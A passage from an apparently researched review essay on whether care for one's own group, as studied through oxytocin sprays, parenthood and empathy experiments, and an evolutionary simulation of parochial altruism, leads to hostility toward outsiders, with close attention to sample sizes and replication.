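In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, attackers on oxytocin were less inclined to fight, and more of them spent nothing. Oxytocin did not change how many defenders contributed or how well they coordinated. The researchers had expected the larger effect in attackers, because people already defend themselves strongly without oxytocin. The tend-and-defend account, by contrast, predicts that oxytocin strengthens defence and has little effect on attack.

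Attackers on oxytocin still won about as often as those on placebo, in 25% of rounds compared with 27%. They tended to attack when the defenders had spent little in the previous two rounds, and to save their money otherwise. When an attack failed, each attacker on oxytocin had about one more unit left than an attacker on placebo. Gains from successful attacks also seemed larger on oxytocin, but this difference was not statistically significant.

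The attackers on oxytocin acted together more efficiently, and the game rewarded them for robbing people, so they need not have disliked the defenders. The result still weakens the claim that oxytocin affects only defence, because a hormone that helps people coordinate can also help them attack.

### Real rivals, refugees and women

The two-pool game used groups of strangers with no history of conflict. *Oxytocin changes behavior and spatio-temporal brain dynamics underlying inter-group conflict in humans* (Schiller, Domes and Heinrichs, 2019) instead studied 86 men who supported rival football clubs or opposing political parties. Each man saw what a fellow supporter or a rival had won or lost in a game of chance. He then received ten points, worth ten cents, which he could keep or use to change the other person's result. Each point he spent added three points to that result or took three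 away.

The other person's winnings cost the player nothing, and nobody would know what he had done or be able to retaliate. So a man who paid to reduce a rival's winnings was showing hostility in the strict sense. On average, men on the placebo did this and men on oxytocin did not. Schiller and colleagues found the change mainly in men who described themselves as low in emotional empathy. This subgroup result is uncertain because only 43 men received each spray, but the overall result is the opposite of what we would expect if oxytocin created ill will toward rivals. The rivals posed no threat in this game, so defensive aggression could still occur in games where rivals do pose a threat.

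Nina Marsh, René Hurlemann and colleagues at the University of Bonn (2017) studied donations to refugees and to local people in need. Oxytocin alone did not make people with negative attitudes toward migrants more generous. When participants received oxytocin and also saw how much their peers had given on average, even those with negative attitudes gave up to 74% more to refugees than before, according to Neuroscience News' *Oxytocin and Social Norms Reduce Xenophobia*.

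In a statement from the University of Bonn, Hurlemann suggested that supervisors, neighbours and friends could set a similar example by publicly expressing support for refugees. But if oxytocin works by making people follow their peers, it could presumably make them less generous among peers who are hostile to refugees. Its effect on conformity also varies. The review *Loneliness and social conformity* describes an experiment in which oxytocin had no overall effect on conformity, but people who had a high need for structure and were strongly drawn to rewards broke group norms more often after taking it.

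For *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024) recruited 204 Israeli students, half of them women, whom earlier experiments on group conflict had mostly left out. They set pairs of players against each other. In each of 30 rounds, a player could keep two units of money or invest them. If more players invested in one pair than in the other, both members of that pair received five units. Investing could therefore help a player's partner and beat the other pair at the same time, so this game can't separate favouritism from hostility.

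Oxytocin had no significant overall effect on investment. The odds of investing in a given round were a little over half as high for women on oxytocin as for women on placebo. Among men, oxytocin made no difference on average. Men on placebo whose testosterone rose during the game invested more, but oxytocin removed this association. Cherki and colleagues did not preregister the study and say it had low power to detect small interactions, so the difference between the sexes needs to be tested again. The study found no sign that oxytocin made either sex more combative.

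Oxytocin's effect may also depend on how outsiders behave. *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses to outgroup acceptance* offers initial evidence that oxytocin may increase Black participants' trust after a friendly encounter with someone of another race and intensify their negative reactions after a rejection.

### Does the spray work?

Findings from studies of oxytocin sprays can hold up poorly, as in the research on trust. In 2005, Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues reported that oxytocin made men more willing to trust a stranger with money. In their game, an investor sends some of his money to a second player, the experimenter triples the amount, and the second player decides how much to return.

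Ten years later, Nave, Camerer and McCullough reviewed the evidence in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* and concluded that the finding had not replicated well. They also criticised studies that compare people's trust with the oxytocin in their blood, because the usual measurements are unreliable. The same doubt applies to *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking*, which links a rise in the body's own oxytocin to less favouritism.

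Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including the 2005 paper's senior author, then ran a much larger replication with 677 men, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. According to the team's own account, the University of Antwerp's *What makes us trust another person?*, oxytocin did not increase trust when the players had brief social contact before the game, as they had in the original experiment. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* quotes the team's 2020 conclusion that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

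In another registered replication, Kroll and colleagues tested 211 people and also found no effect. They then combined their data with data from 321 participants in Declerck's study and tested whether any effect was small enough to disregard, not only whether it differed from zero. It was small enough, at least for most laboratory studies, which could never recruit enough people to detect it.

Declerck's data contained a hint that oxytocin might increase trust among men who are usually distrustful, if the players had no contact before the game. In 2026, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues confirmed this in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, a preregistered experiment with 359 such men. Those given oxytocin sent about 15% more money to an anonymous stranger. Adding 219 men from an earlier sample raised the estimate to 16.9%, but the result from the new men alone is the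 stronger test because the idea had come from earlier data. Ernst Fehr, one of the researchers, suggested in the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* that the hormone may make people more confident that others will cooperate or less afraid of being cheated. The spray therefore seems to affect behaviour in some people, but much more narrowly than the first reports implied.

Small samples are a large part of the problem. Walum and colleagues (2016) estimated that the average oxytocin study in healthy people had only a 16% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a real effect of typical size, which they put at 0.28 standard deviations. An experiment with about 25 people on each spray, like the first one in De Dreu's 2010 paper, reaches statistical significance only if the measured difference is at least about 0.57 standard deviations. If the true effect is of typical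 size, a significant result from such an experiment will therefore exaggerate it at least twofold.

Low power also makes a larger share of the positive results false. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas about oxytocin and 10 are true. At 16% power, they will detect one or two of the true ones. At the usual 5% threshold, four or five of the 90 false ones will also produce positive results, so about three quarters of the positive results will be wrong. If 50 of the ideas are true, about a quarter will be wrong. Walum and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of published positive findings were false, which assumes that most of the ideas tested were wrong.

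Journals also tend to reject studies that find nothing. Lane and colleagues (2016) described this in their own laboratory in Belgium, which ran eight oxytocin studies on 453 people between 2009 and 2014. These studies led to five publications, only one of which reported a null result, although the experiments had often failed to produce the expected effects. Anyone reading only the published papers would have thought the spray worked much better than it did.

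Small studies that find no effect are weak evidence too. *Revisiting non-significant effects of intranasal oxytocin using equivalence tests* examined 34 null results from one laboratory's unpublished data and found that about three quarters were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect. De Dreu's 2010 experiments found no increase in hostility, as measured by the second pool in the game, but they were also too small to rule out a modest one.

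It is also unclear how much oxytocin from a nasal spray reaches the brain. The hormone crosses poorly from the blood into the brain, and researchers hope that some of it travels along nerves in the nose instead. Leng and Ludwig (2016) estimated that only about 0.005% of a nasal dose reaches the fluid around the brain within an hour. Lee and colleagues (2020) later gave macaques a chemically labelled form of oxytocin through the nose and found some of it in several brain regions, but this doesn't show whether enough gets in to change behaviour. The spray also raises oxytocin levels in the blood, so some of its effects could begin outside the brain.

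### Which findings have independent support?

Several laboratories have found that oxytocin increases favouritism. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* reports that people given oxytocin felt warmer toward their own country's people and flag, though not toward its other cultural symbols or consumer products. Van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg's meta-analysis of the early trust experiments found that oxytocin increased trust in the in-group and did not change trust in the out-group, according to *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder*. But combining small studies does not correct their exaggerated effects. The finding is plausible, but the large preregistered trials described above tested trust in strangers rather than favouritism, and none repeated the two-pool game.

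The evidence that oxytocin makes people fight threatening outsiders comes mainly from De Dreu and his collaborators, and even their results aren't very consistent. Oxytocin increased defensive refusals in the 2010 paper. In the 2012 paper, it did so only when the man himself was safe, and in the 2019 paper it had no detectable effect on defence. The 2019 finding about well-timed attacks comes from only one experiment, though a large one.

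No laboratory has established that oxytocin makes people want to harm outsiders who pose no threat. De Dreu's team looked for this effect in 2010 but did not find it, and they said in the 2012 paper that there was no evidence for it. Schiller's team in Freiburg found that oxytocin reduced hostility, and the Bonn team found that it could increase generosity toward refugees. Markus Heinrichs, who worked on the Freiburg study, also signed the 2011 letter against De Dreu's interpretation, so these results would be more convincing if a group with no stake in the dispute repeated them.

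## Does caring for a child or a victim make people harsher toward others?

The volunteers in the oxytocin experiments had nobody to look after. Other psychologists have studied people who do have someone to care about, either their own child or a stranger whose troubles they have just heard about. This evidence bears more directly on caring, but researchers can't randomly assign people to become parents, and some of the best-known experiments on sympathy are small.

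### Parents' fear of strangers

Parents fear strangers more than the danger warrants. *Parental Precaution* (Hahn-Holbrook, Holbrook and Haselton, 2011) cites American figures, now decades old, in which abuse and killing by strangers account for less than 1% of the harm to children. Car accidents cause 41% of children's deaths from non-natural causes, yet parents worry about the two dangers at similar rates. The review explains these fears as suited to the world in which humans evolved. Among the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, people from other groups caused 56% of deaths between the ages of 4 and 14. Sensational news reports probably add to the fear.

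In *The vigilant parent*, Eibach and Mock (2011) tested whether reminding people that they are parents makes them warier. The reminder was only a question about whether they had children, asked before the main questions. Parents who had answered it trusted strangers less than non-parents did and made less trusting choices in hypothetical economic games. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2013) point out in *Stranger danger* that without the reminder, parents were no more distrustful than anyone else.

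This is odd if caring for a child makes people suspicious, because a toddler's parents should already have the child in mind without a questionnaire reminding them. Psychologists have also had trouble repeating many experiments in which a brief reminder changes people's attitudes. Even if the effect is real, people can distrust others without being hostile to them.

Fessler's team studied whether parents picture a threatening man as bigger than non-parents do. Earlier experiments had found that people imagine an opponent as taller and more muscular when they know he has a knife or a gun, as if they represented his overall advantage as body size. The team had 609 married Americans aged 26 to 35, about three quarters of them parents, read a story in which an unfamiliar man follows and approaches them in a dark car park. They then guessed his height and chose drawings that matched his build.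 Parents pictured a bigger man, by about 0.36 standard deviations on the combined scale, and parenthood accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers.

Parents did not rate the man as significantly more dangerous or ill-intentioned than non-parents did. Fessler and colleagues suggest that everyone already found him so menacing that parents had little room to rate him higher. But the average ratings were close to 5 on a nine-point scale, which seems to leave plenty of room.

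Some participants read a version of the story in which they had a child with them. For parents, whether the child was their own or a neighbour's made no significant difference. Non-parents who imagined themselves with the neighbour's child found the man more threatening than non-parents who imagined themselves alone. Being responsible for a small child may therefore make people warier even when the child means little to them, which doesn't fit well with the idea that suspicion comes from love for one's own child.

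The researchers then showed 111 women on the streets of Southern California a photograph of an angry man, described as a convicted criminal. Mothers again pictured a larger body than other women did, by about 0.8 standard deviations before adjusting for age, income and other differences. Mothers had no weaker grips and were no less confident that they could defend themselves, so neither strength nor confidence explains the result. But most of the mothers had children with them, and most of the other women were alone. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but only 14 mothers were alone and only seven non-mothers had children with them, so the adjustment was based on little data.

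Someone who imagines an opponent as larger is presumably less inclined to attack him. Fessler and colleagues expected parents to avoid fights, since an injured parent is less able to provide for a child. They cite evidence that men and women closely involved in raising children commit fewer crimes, and that parents say they are less likely than non-parents to take risks when competing within their group or against another. Fathers' testosterone also falls after the birth of a child. But when the child is directly threatened, their account predicts that a parent will be readier to fight than anyone else.

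### Breastfeeding and retaliation

Jennifer Hahn-Holbrook also led what she believed was the first experiment on whether nursing makes women more aggressive, as it does many other mammals. The Association for Psychological Science describes it in *Like Mama Bears, Nursing Mothers Defend Babies With A Vengeance*. She recruited 18 women who were breastfeeding, 17 who were feeding their babies formula and 20 who had no children. Each woman thought she was competing in a reaction-time test against another participant, who was actually a research assistant behaving rudely. The winner of each round could punish the loser with a blast of noise, and chose how loud and long it was. The babies were in the next room. Welsh reports in *Breast-Feeding Makes Women 'Mama Bears'* that the women were really playing against a computer.

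The breastfeeding mothers gave blasts more than twice as loud and long as those of the women without children, and nearly twice those of the formula-feeding mothers. Their systolic blood pressure during the contest was 10 to 12 points lower, which the researchers took as a sign that nursing reduces fear, making it easier to fight back.

The formula-feeding mothers also had a baby to love and protect, but they were no more aggressive than women without children, according to Pacific Standard's *Don't Mess With Breastfeeding Women*. Similarly, virgin mice that looked after pups seldom attacked intruders. In both cases, aggression was more closely associated with the physical state of motherhood than with caring for young. But the women had chosen how to feed their babies, so the groups may have differed in temperament, health or income from the start. The study was also very small, and Hahn-Holbrook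 was planning a larger one.

The opponent had been rude to the women and had not threatened their babies, so the blasts are evidence of retaliation and don't show how nursing mothers would treat a polite stranger. They also can't show whether the women wanted the opponent to suffer for its own sake or only wanted to discourage her rudeness.

### Reminders of caring and prejudice

*We Take Care of Our Own* (Gilead and Liberman, 2014) is the most direct test of whether thinking about caring worsens attitudes toward another group. It reports three studies with a total of 866 people. To bring caregiving to mind, Gilead and Liberman, for example, asked parents to recall the first week after their baby's birth or showed them pictures of babies. They predicted that this would increase bias against the other group only if that group seemed dangerous.

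In one study, 450 Americans, most without children, rated their attitudes toward Arab Americans. Some had first read about a threat from the out-group and others about a natural disaster. Thinking about caregiving increased bias in those who had read about the out-group threat but not in those who had read about the disaster. Gilead and Liberman found the same pattern with different populations, reminders and measures, which supports the finding better than a single experiment would.

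This study measured bias as the difference between people's attitudes toward their own group and toward the other one. Suppose a woman rates her own group 7 out of 10 and Arab Americans 5. After looking at pictures of babies, she rates them 8 and 5. Her bias has grown from 2 to 3, although she thinks no worse of Arab Americans than before. Ratings of 7 and 4 would have given the same increase. So the result shows a stronger preference for insiders, but not necessarily any ill will toward outsiders. The effect also required a threat, which suggests defensiveness rather than a general dislike of outsiders.

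Cheon and Esposito, in *Brief Exposure to Infants Activates Social and Intergroup Vigilance* (2020), tested whether babies have this effect without any mention of a threat. They showed 404 Americans ten photographs of either white babies, women, men or puppies, then asked for their opinions of various groups, including Arabs and undocumented immigrants. The pictures of babies had no significant effect on bias and didn't make people more conservative or authoritarian. Those who saw babies rated the world as very slightly *less* dangerous than the others did.

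Cheon and Esposito then looked for an effect among people who had responded warmly to the babies. The warmer these people felt toward the babies, the more conservative and authoritarian they were and the more dangerous they thought the world was, though they were no more biased against any group. But the researchers had not planned this analysis as a test of their main prediction, and they warned that some of the results were statistically weak. They also hadn't assigned people to feel more or less warmth, so the pattern may exist because people with traditional views are fonder of babies.

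In their second study, 253 white participants at an Italian university saw either puppies or babies of different ethnic groups. Those who saw babies of their own group showed more bias against immigrants and Arabs than those who saw babies of another group. This supports Gilead and Liberman, and suggests that it matters whose children people have in mind. Seeing an Arab baby, for example, might make an Italian adult care without making him more suspicious of Arabs. However, this result compares only the two groups who saw babies, so the difference could also arise because out-group babies made people more tolerant.

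### Parenthood and social conservatism

Nicholas Kerry and Damian Murray have looked for broader changes in parents' politics. In one of their earlier studies, of 352 adults from 34 countries, people who were more motivated to care for children tended to be more socially conservative. PsyPost reports that when they reminded 350 American parents that they were parents, they found no change in the parents' politics, although those more motivated to care again tended to be more socially conservative.

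Kerry and colleagues (2022) tested the question again with larger samples, using a task about looking after a child in a preregistered experiment with 376 people and another with 1,924. Social conservatism rose among those who engaged strongly with the task. This weakens the result, because people chose how much to engage, and those who engaged strongly may already have differed from the rest. The team also surveyed 2,610 people in ten countries and analysed answers from 426,444 people in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Parents and people with stronger parental motives were more socially conservative.

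The survey evidence is very broad, and the association between having children and social conservatism is unlikely to be a fluke. It doesn't establish that having children makes people conservative, since conservative people may want more children or have them earlier. More importantly for outsiders, social conservatism includes views on matters such as abortion and sexual behaviour, so a father who becomes stricter about what appears on television has not necessarily become harsher toward foreigners.

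Marlise Hofer and colleagues asked 410 adults, with and without children, how strongly they felt inclined to protect children and to nurture them, then had them judge wrongdoing by adults or by children. More protective people judged adults more harshly, while more nurturing people judged children more leniently. Nurturing feelings did not account for any of the harshness toward adults. The data are correlational and the wrongdoers were not members of a rival group, but the results suggest that a person can be quite tender without being very severe.

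Later writers have sometimes overstated these findings. Proietti and colleagues (2026) cite Gilead and Liberman, among other sources, for the claim that parents are more biased against out-groups than non-parents. But Gilead and Liberman mainly compared people who had just thought about caregiving with people who had not, and many participants had no children. Proietti and colleagues also cite Fessler's team for the claim that parents see male strangers as more menacing, although the clear difference in that study concerned the man's size.

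### Sympathy for one sick child

Researchers can randomly assign people to feel sympathy in an experiment, which avoids one problem with studies of parents. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades using such experiments to argue that people sometimes help others for their own sake. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson and colleagues (1995) showed that this motive can also lead people to act unjustly.

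In one experiment, students heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her life more comfortable. Researchers asked some students to listen objectively and others to imagine how she felt. The students could then move Sheri into a group that would receive help immediately, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third of those who had listened objectively moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had imagined her feelings.

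A difference of 40 percentage points is large, but each condition had only about 30 students, so the true effect could be far smaller. Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment directly. In later experiments with hundreds of participants, similar instructions increased people's sympathy but did not make them share more money with a stranger or offer more help. Those experiments did not test queue-jumping, so they don't contradict Batson's result, but they make an effect this large seem less likely.

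The students had no reason to dislike the other children on the list. They gave Sheri's welfare more weight than that of children they knew only as entries on a waiting list. This is priority, or selectivity if they forgot about the others altogether. In the paper's other experiment, participants who favoured the person they felt for agreed with the other participants that this was less fair and less moral. They had not come to believe that the others deserved less. Batson and colleagues concluded that sympathy and justice are separate motives, and that either can be stronger when they conflict.

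Within the story, the students' decision still harmed the other children. A needier child would wait longer because the students had heard Sheri speak and knew her name. If they had heard interviews with all the children, their sympathies might have cancelled out, or they might have found the decision unbearable.

### Hot sauce for a competitor

In Batson's experiments, harm to others was a side effect of helping. Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin of the University at Buffalo tested whether sympathy could lead people to inflict pain on someone who had done nothing wrong (*Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others*, 2014).

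The first study, reported by Medical Xpress (2014), was about people who had harmed someone close to the participant. Participants who felt more empathy for the victim were more aggressive toward the perpetrator, but only if they saw the victim as distressed. The aggression was therefore directed at someone who had provoked it.

The second study removed the provocation. According to The Independent's *Empathy is linked to violence and aggression, say US psychologists*, 162 participants read about a student who was short of money and, in one of two versions, upset about it. The student was about to compete against another stranger for a cash prize, and the participants decided how much painfully hot sauce the competitor had to eat. Participants whom the researchers had led to empathise with the student assigned more sauce, but only when the student was upset.

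The result also depended on which variants of the oxytocin and vasopressin receptor genes the participants carried, which is a reason for caution. There were about 40 people for each combination of story and instructions, before dividing them by genes, and with so many possible combinations, chance alone can easily produce a pattern that looks meaningful. Claims that a single gene variant alters a complicated social behaviour have also often failed to replicate.

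If the finding is sound, it is a clear case of offensive aggression on another person's behalf. University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014) says the participants did not act out of anger or a feeling of personal threat. In Medical News Today, Poulin compared their behavior to that of parents who do something destructive to another contestant so that their own child will win.

That comparison also explains why the experiment doesn't demonstrate hostility. The competitor's pain was useful because someone with a burning mouth will probably do worse in the contest. A participant who cared a lot about the poor student and only a little about the competitor would assign more sauce without taking pleasure in it. Buffone and Poulin could have tested for hostility by serving the sauce after the contest, when it could no longer help the student.

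### Empathy for two groups at once

Outside the laboratory, people often feel for both sides. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) asked Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans. They measured people's empathy for their own group and for the other group, and called the gap between the two parochial empathy. They then compared these measures with people's willingness to help the other group and their support for passive harm, which means leaving people to suffer or excluding them from help.

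The gap predicted these attitudes better than a person's general tendency to feel concern for others. For example, a Hungarian who scored 80 out of 100 for empathy with Hungarians and 70 for empathy with refugees would have a gap of 10 points, while one who scored 50 and 20 would have a gap of 30. The first would be likely to treat refugees better.

Bruneau and colleagues found that empathy for one's own group and empathy for the out-group each had a separate association with the outcome. Among people with equal empathy for the out-group, those who felt more for their own group were more willing to see the out-group harmed. So the gap between the two doesn't seem to predict harm simply because people who feel little for refugees don't help them. The result held in all three settings, which counts as replication within the study, although the data are correlational.

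This result doesn't demonstrate hostility toward outsiders. The weighted sum from the start of the report gives a simpler explanation, because we would expect passive harm from people who give insiders priority. Suppose a policy would raise insiders' welfare by 1 unit and lower outsiders' welfare by 3. A voter who gives insiders a weight of 1 and outsiders a weight of 0.5 opposes it, because 1 − 1.5 is negative. If her weight for insiders rises to 2 and her weight for outsiders stays the same, the sum becomes 2 − 1.5, and she supports the policy. Her stronger attachment to insiders has made her more dangerous to outsiders, though she wishes them no more harm than before.

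In *Minding the Gap*, the same team had already narrowed the gap with short descriptions of what people were thinking and feeling, and by drawing attention away from the groups those people belonged to. They concluded that such descriptions may do more good by making empathy less parochial than by increasing it overall.

### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom has made the best-known argument that empathy is a bad guide to right and wrong, notably in his book *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what you think another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. We find it easier to empathise with people who are attractive, nearby or similar to us, and we can't feel a thousand times as much for a thousand victims as for one. Empathy with a victim can also turn into a desire to hurt whoever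 seems responsible. Bloom instead recommends "rational compassion", which means wanting people to do well, without sharing their pain, and using reason to decide how to help them.

The case of Sheri Summers is an almost perfect example of his argument. The students who imagined her feelings helped her at the expense of others whose needs were greater. Buffone and Poulin's experiment fits the darker part of his argument, if it replicates.

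Some defend caring by arguing that compassion lacks the faults of empathy. The neuroscientists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer and their colleagues trained volunteers in both. After practising empathy, the volunteers felt worse when they watched films of people suffering. Training in compassion, in which they practised warm wishes toward others, reduced their distress and increased their positive feelings. Bloom has used this research to support his distinction between empathy and compassion.

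But the studies of harm were mainly about compassion rather than shared pain. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson defines the emotion he studies as sympathy, compassion, tenderness and the like for someone in need. Poulin likewise told Medical News Today that the feelings that predict aggression are "empathic concern, or compassion". So the warm concern that Bloom prefers is much the same emotion that led people to move Sheri up the list. The instruction to imagine her feelings may also have produced some shared distress, but nothing in these experiments shows that compassion alone would have been impartial. If rational compassion is safer, that must be mostly because the reasoning reminds people of the other children on the list.

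Training could still make concern less selective. Helen Weng and colleagues (2013) had 20 people practise compassion for two weeks, first for a loved one, then for themselves, a stranger and someone they found difficult. Another 21 practised thinking about upsetting events in a less upsetting way. Everyone then watched one player in a game treat another unfairly, and could spend their own money to make the unfair player give some of his to the victim. The compassion group spent nearly twice as much. Their spending helped a victim they had never met, but it also took money from the unfair player. Because he had behaved badly, the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated an innocent competitor like the one in the hot sauce study.

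A different reply to Bloom is that empathy itself isn't to blame. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) compares groups of exceptionally altruistic people, including effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. It argues that parochial bias is neither built into empathy nor a necessary result of it, because attention, beliefs and other motives determine whom people empathise with. On this view, people should learn to feel more for distant strangers rather than less for everyone. But exceptional altruists show at most that strong empathy and wide concern can go together. Making ordinary people more empathetic might only make them more devoted to their friends.

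Bruneau and colleagues' results support part of each position. Empathy for insiders was associated with more harm, as Bloom would predict, while empathy for outsiders was associated with less. Bloom can answer that empathy for outsiders is hard to produce and harder to spread evenly. The experiments that narrowed the gap between the two kinds of empathy had to describe the people concerned, which would be hard to do for all eight billion people.

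Too little concern for others also has risks. In *Turning off the empathy switch*, Takamatsu (2018) gave 275 people dilemmas in which they could harm one person to save several. Those who felt less concern for the victim were more willing to do it. If saving more people is right, their detachment helped them choose well. But it also left them less reluctant to hurt an innocent person, and that reluctance would be valuable whenever the supposed greater good was only a benefit to their own side.

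## Can care exist without hostility to outsiders?

Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist William Graham Sumner argued that loyalty to one's own group and hatred of outsiders grow together, because war over scarce resources produces both. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that people become attached to their own group first, and may then feel anything from mild liking to hatred toward other groups. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, agreed with Allport, but noted that most researchers still assumed something closer to Sumner's view.

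### A simulation of altruism and war

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, gave Sumner's idea a precise evolutionary form. Their computer simulation contains 20 groups of early human foragers, each with 26 members of the same generation. Each person carries two hypothetical genes. One determines whether he is an altruist, who helps his group at his own expense. The other determines whether he is parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Together they give four types:

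| Type | Pays to help the group | Gains from peaceful contact with other groups | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |

Altruism and parochialism both lower a person's own payoff. An altruist gives up 0.01 units to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share equally, so less than 0.001 comes back to him. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, up to 0.026 in total. A parochial person gains nothing from these meetings. People with higher payoffs have more children.

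In every generation, each group meets another, and the simulation works out what happens in four steps:

1. The meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − T₁T₂, where T₁ and T₂ are the shares of tolerant people in the two groups.
2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore avoid fighting.
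3. In a war, 14% of the fighters on each side die. The side with more fighters either wins or draws.
4. If it wins, it also kills some of the losing group's survivors. The share it kills is 2.5 times the difference in step 2. The winners' children then fill the empty places.

Suppose parochial altruists make up 60% of one group and 40% of another, and everyone else is tolerant. When the groups meet, the meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76%, and one in five hostile meetings leads to war. If the stronger group wins, it kills half of the losers who survived the fighting, and it would kill all of them if the groups' shares of parochial altruists differed by 40 percentage points instead of 20.

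Tolerant altruists do badly because their selfish neighbours enjoy the shared benefit without contributing to it. Parochial non-altruists lose the gains from peaceful contact with outsiders and win no territory, because they won't risk their lives. A parochial altruist helps selfish neighbours, loses the gains from peaceful contact and may die in battle, so he would expect more children if he were less generous or less hostile. But groups with many parochial altruists tend to defeat groups with few, and the winners' children, many of them parochial altruists too, take over the losers' land. The genes for altruism and parochialism can therefore spread together, although neither does well alone.

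The simulated population spent most of its time in either a peaceful state or a warlike one. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. War in that state killed 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of the rate Bowles had estimated from archaeology and studies of foragers.

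The result depends on several assumptions, including that a peaceful group cannot grow, however generous its members are. Choi and Bowles wanted to isolate the effect of war, so they left out another way for altruism to spread, in which generous groups prosper and send out more emigrants. The simulation therefore shows that war could have helped altruism to evolve, but not that altruism needed war.

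The simulation also leaves out people who feel no hostility toward outsiders but fight when outsiders attack. Its tolerant altruists stay out of every war, even one that will wipe out their group. A real parent or soldier can defend others without hating the attacker, and a population of such people might do as well in war as parochial altruists while keeping the benefits of peace.

Parochial altruism also becomes rarer when groups are larger, when more people move between them or when winners kill fewer civilians. Choi and Bowles acknowledge that nobody has found the two genes, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible. A cultural version, in which people's preferences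 change within a lifetime or a few generations, has not been ruled out.

The altruism in this model is generosity toward a group of 26, most of whom are not close relatives. A mother's care for her own child can evolve under Hamilton's rule without wars between groups.

### In-group love and out-group hate

Brewer's main evidence against Sumner comes from a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, which she published with Donald Campbell in 1976. Almost every group rated itself as more trustworthy, friendly and honest than the others. But the correlation between how well a group thought of itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was almost exactly zero. One person told the researchers, "we have our ways and they have their ways." With only 30 groups, a true correlation of about 0.3 in either direction could still produce this result, so the survey is evidence only against a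 close link.

Brewer also cites experiments in which researchers divided strangers into groups on trivial grounds and asked them to share out money or other rewards. People readily gave more to their own group, but they were reluctant to make outsiders suffer. The favouritism almost disappeared when they had to share out costs or other unpleasant things instead.

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined many experiments in which people could pay to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders by 0.32 standard deviations. With a gap this size, a random person paired with an insider would cooperate more than one paired with an outsider about 59% of the time. The meta-analysis attributes the gap to favouritism toward insiders rather than derogation of outsiders. This is good evidence about everyday cooperation, but hostility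 could easily go undetected because most such games give players no way to attack anyone.

The gap was only 0.19 standard deviations when one person divided money and the other had no say, but it rose to 0.42 when each player's result depended on what the other did. This fits the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's theory that people treat a group as a network in which someone will eventually return a favour. They therefore want to keep a good reputation within it (Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, 2026, *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*). In a 1997 experiment by Jin and Yamagishi, players favoured an insider only if the insider also knew that the two of them were in the same group. If the theory is right, much of the favouritism in these games comes from expecting something back, and only a small part from caring.

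In *Parochial altruism* (2016), Yamagishi and Mifune tested three predictions of the evolutionary account against laboratory experiments. The first was that people would help their group unconditionally, which they did not. The second was that people would attack outsiders without provocation or hope of gain, even when attacking left them worse off, but the evidence was mostly against this. The third was that the most cooperative people within a group would be the most aggressive toward outsiders, and the results were mixed. Small laboratory games are a weak test of what happened in prehistoric wars, but they are a better test of whether people today are generally ready to attack outsiders, and they gave little evidence of this.

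Imagawa and colleagues did find that people trusted outsiders less than strangers whose group they didn't know. They told 287 people in Japan that they had been grouped by their taste in paintings. Each person then chose between a safe 100 yen and an option that paid 200 yen if their partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. People took the risk 78% of the time with insiders, 71% with strangers whose group was unknown and 66% with outsiders. This looks like distrust rather than malice, because people were avoiding the risk with outsiders they expected to choose the safe option. The researchers had not predicted this result and warned that it might be a fluke.

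*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, however, describes evidence that people can enjoy a rival group's misfortunes, and that this pleasure is distinct from empathy for their own group. The football and political party supporters in Schiller's experiment paid to reduce their rivals' winnings when they had not taken oxytocin. But these groups had an established rivalry, unlike groups formed by taste in paintings.

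Favouritism also does a lot of harm without hostility. In *With malice toward none* (2014), Greenwald and Pettigrew argue that helping members of an advantaged group produces discrimination at least as readily as harming everyone else does.

### Measuring both preferences at once

If caring for insiders led to hostility, the most caring people should be the harshest toward outsiders. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* reports that people in every country studied favoured insiders, and that generous people discriminated more than selfish people did. This does not show that generous people are more hostile, because selfish people keep their money whoever their partner is and so have no opportunity to discriminate.

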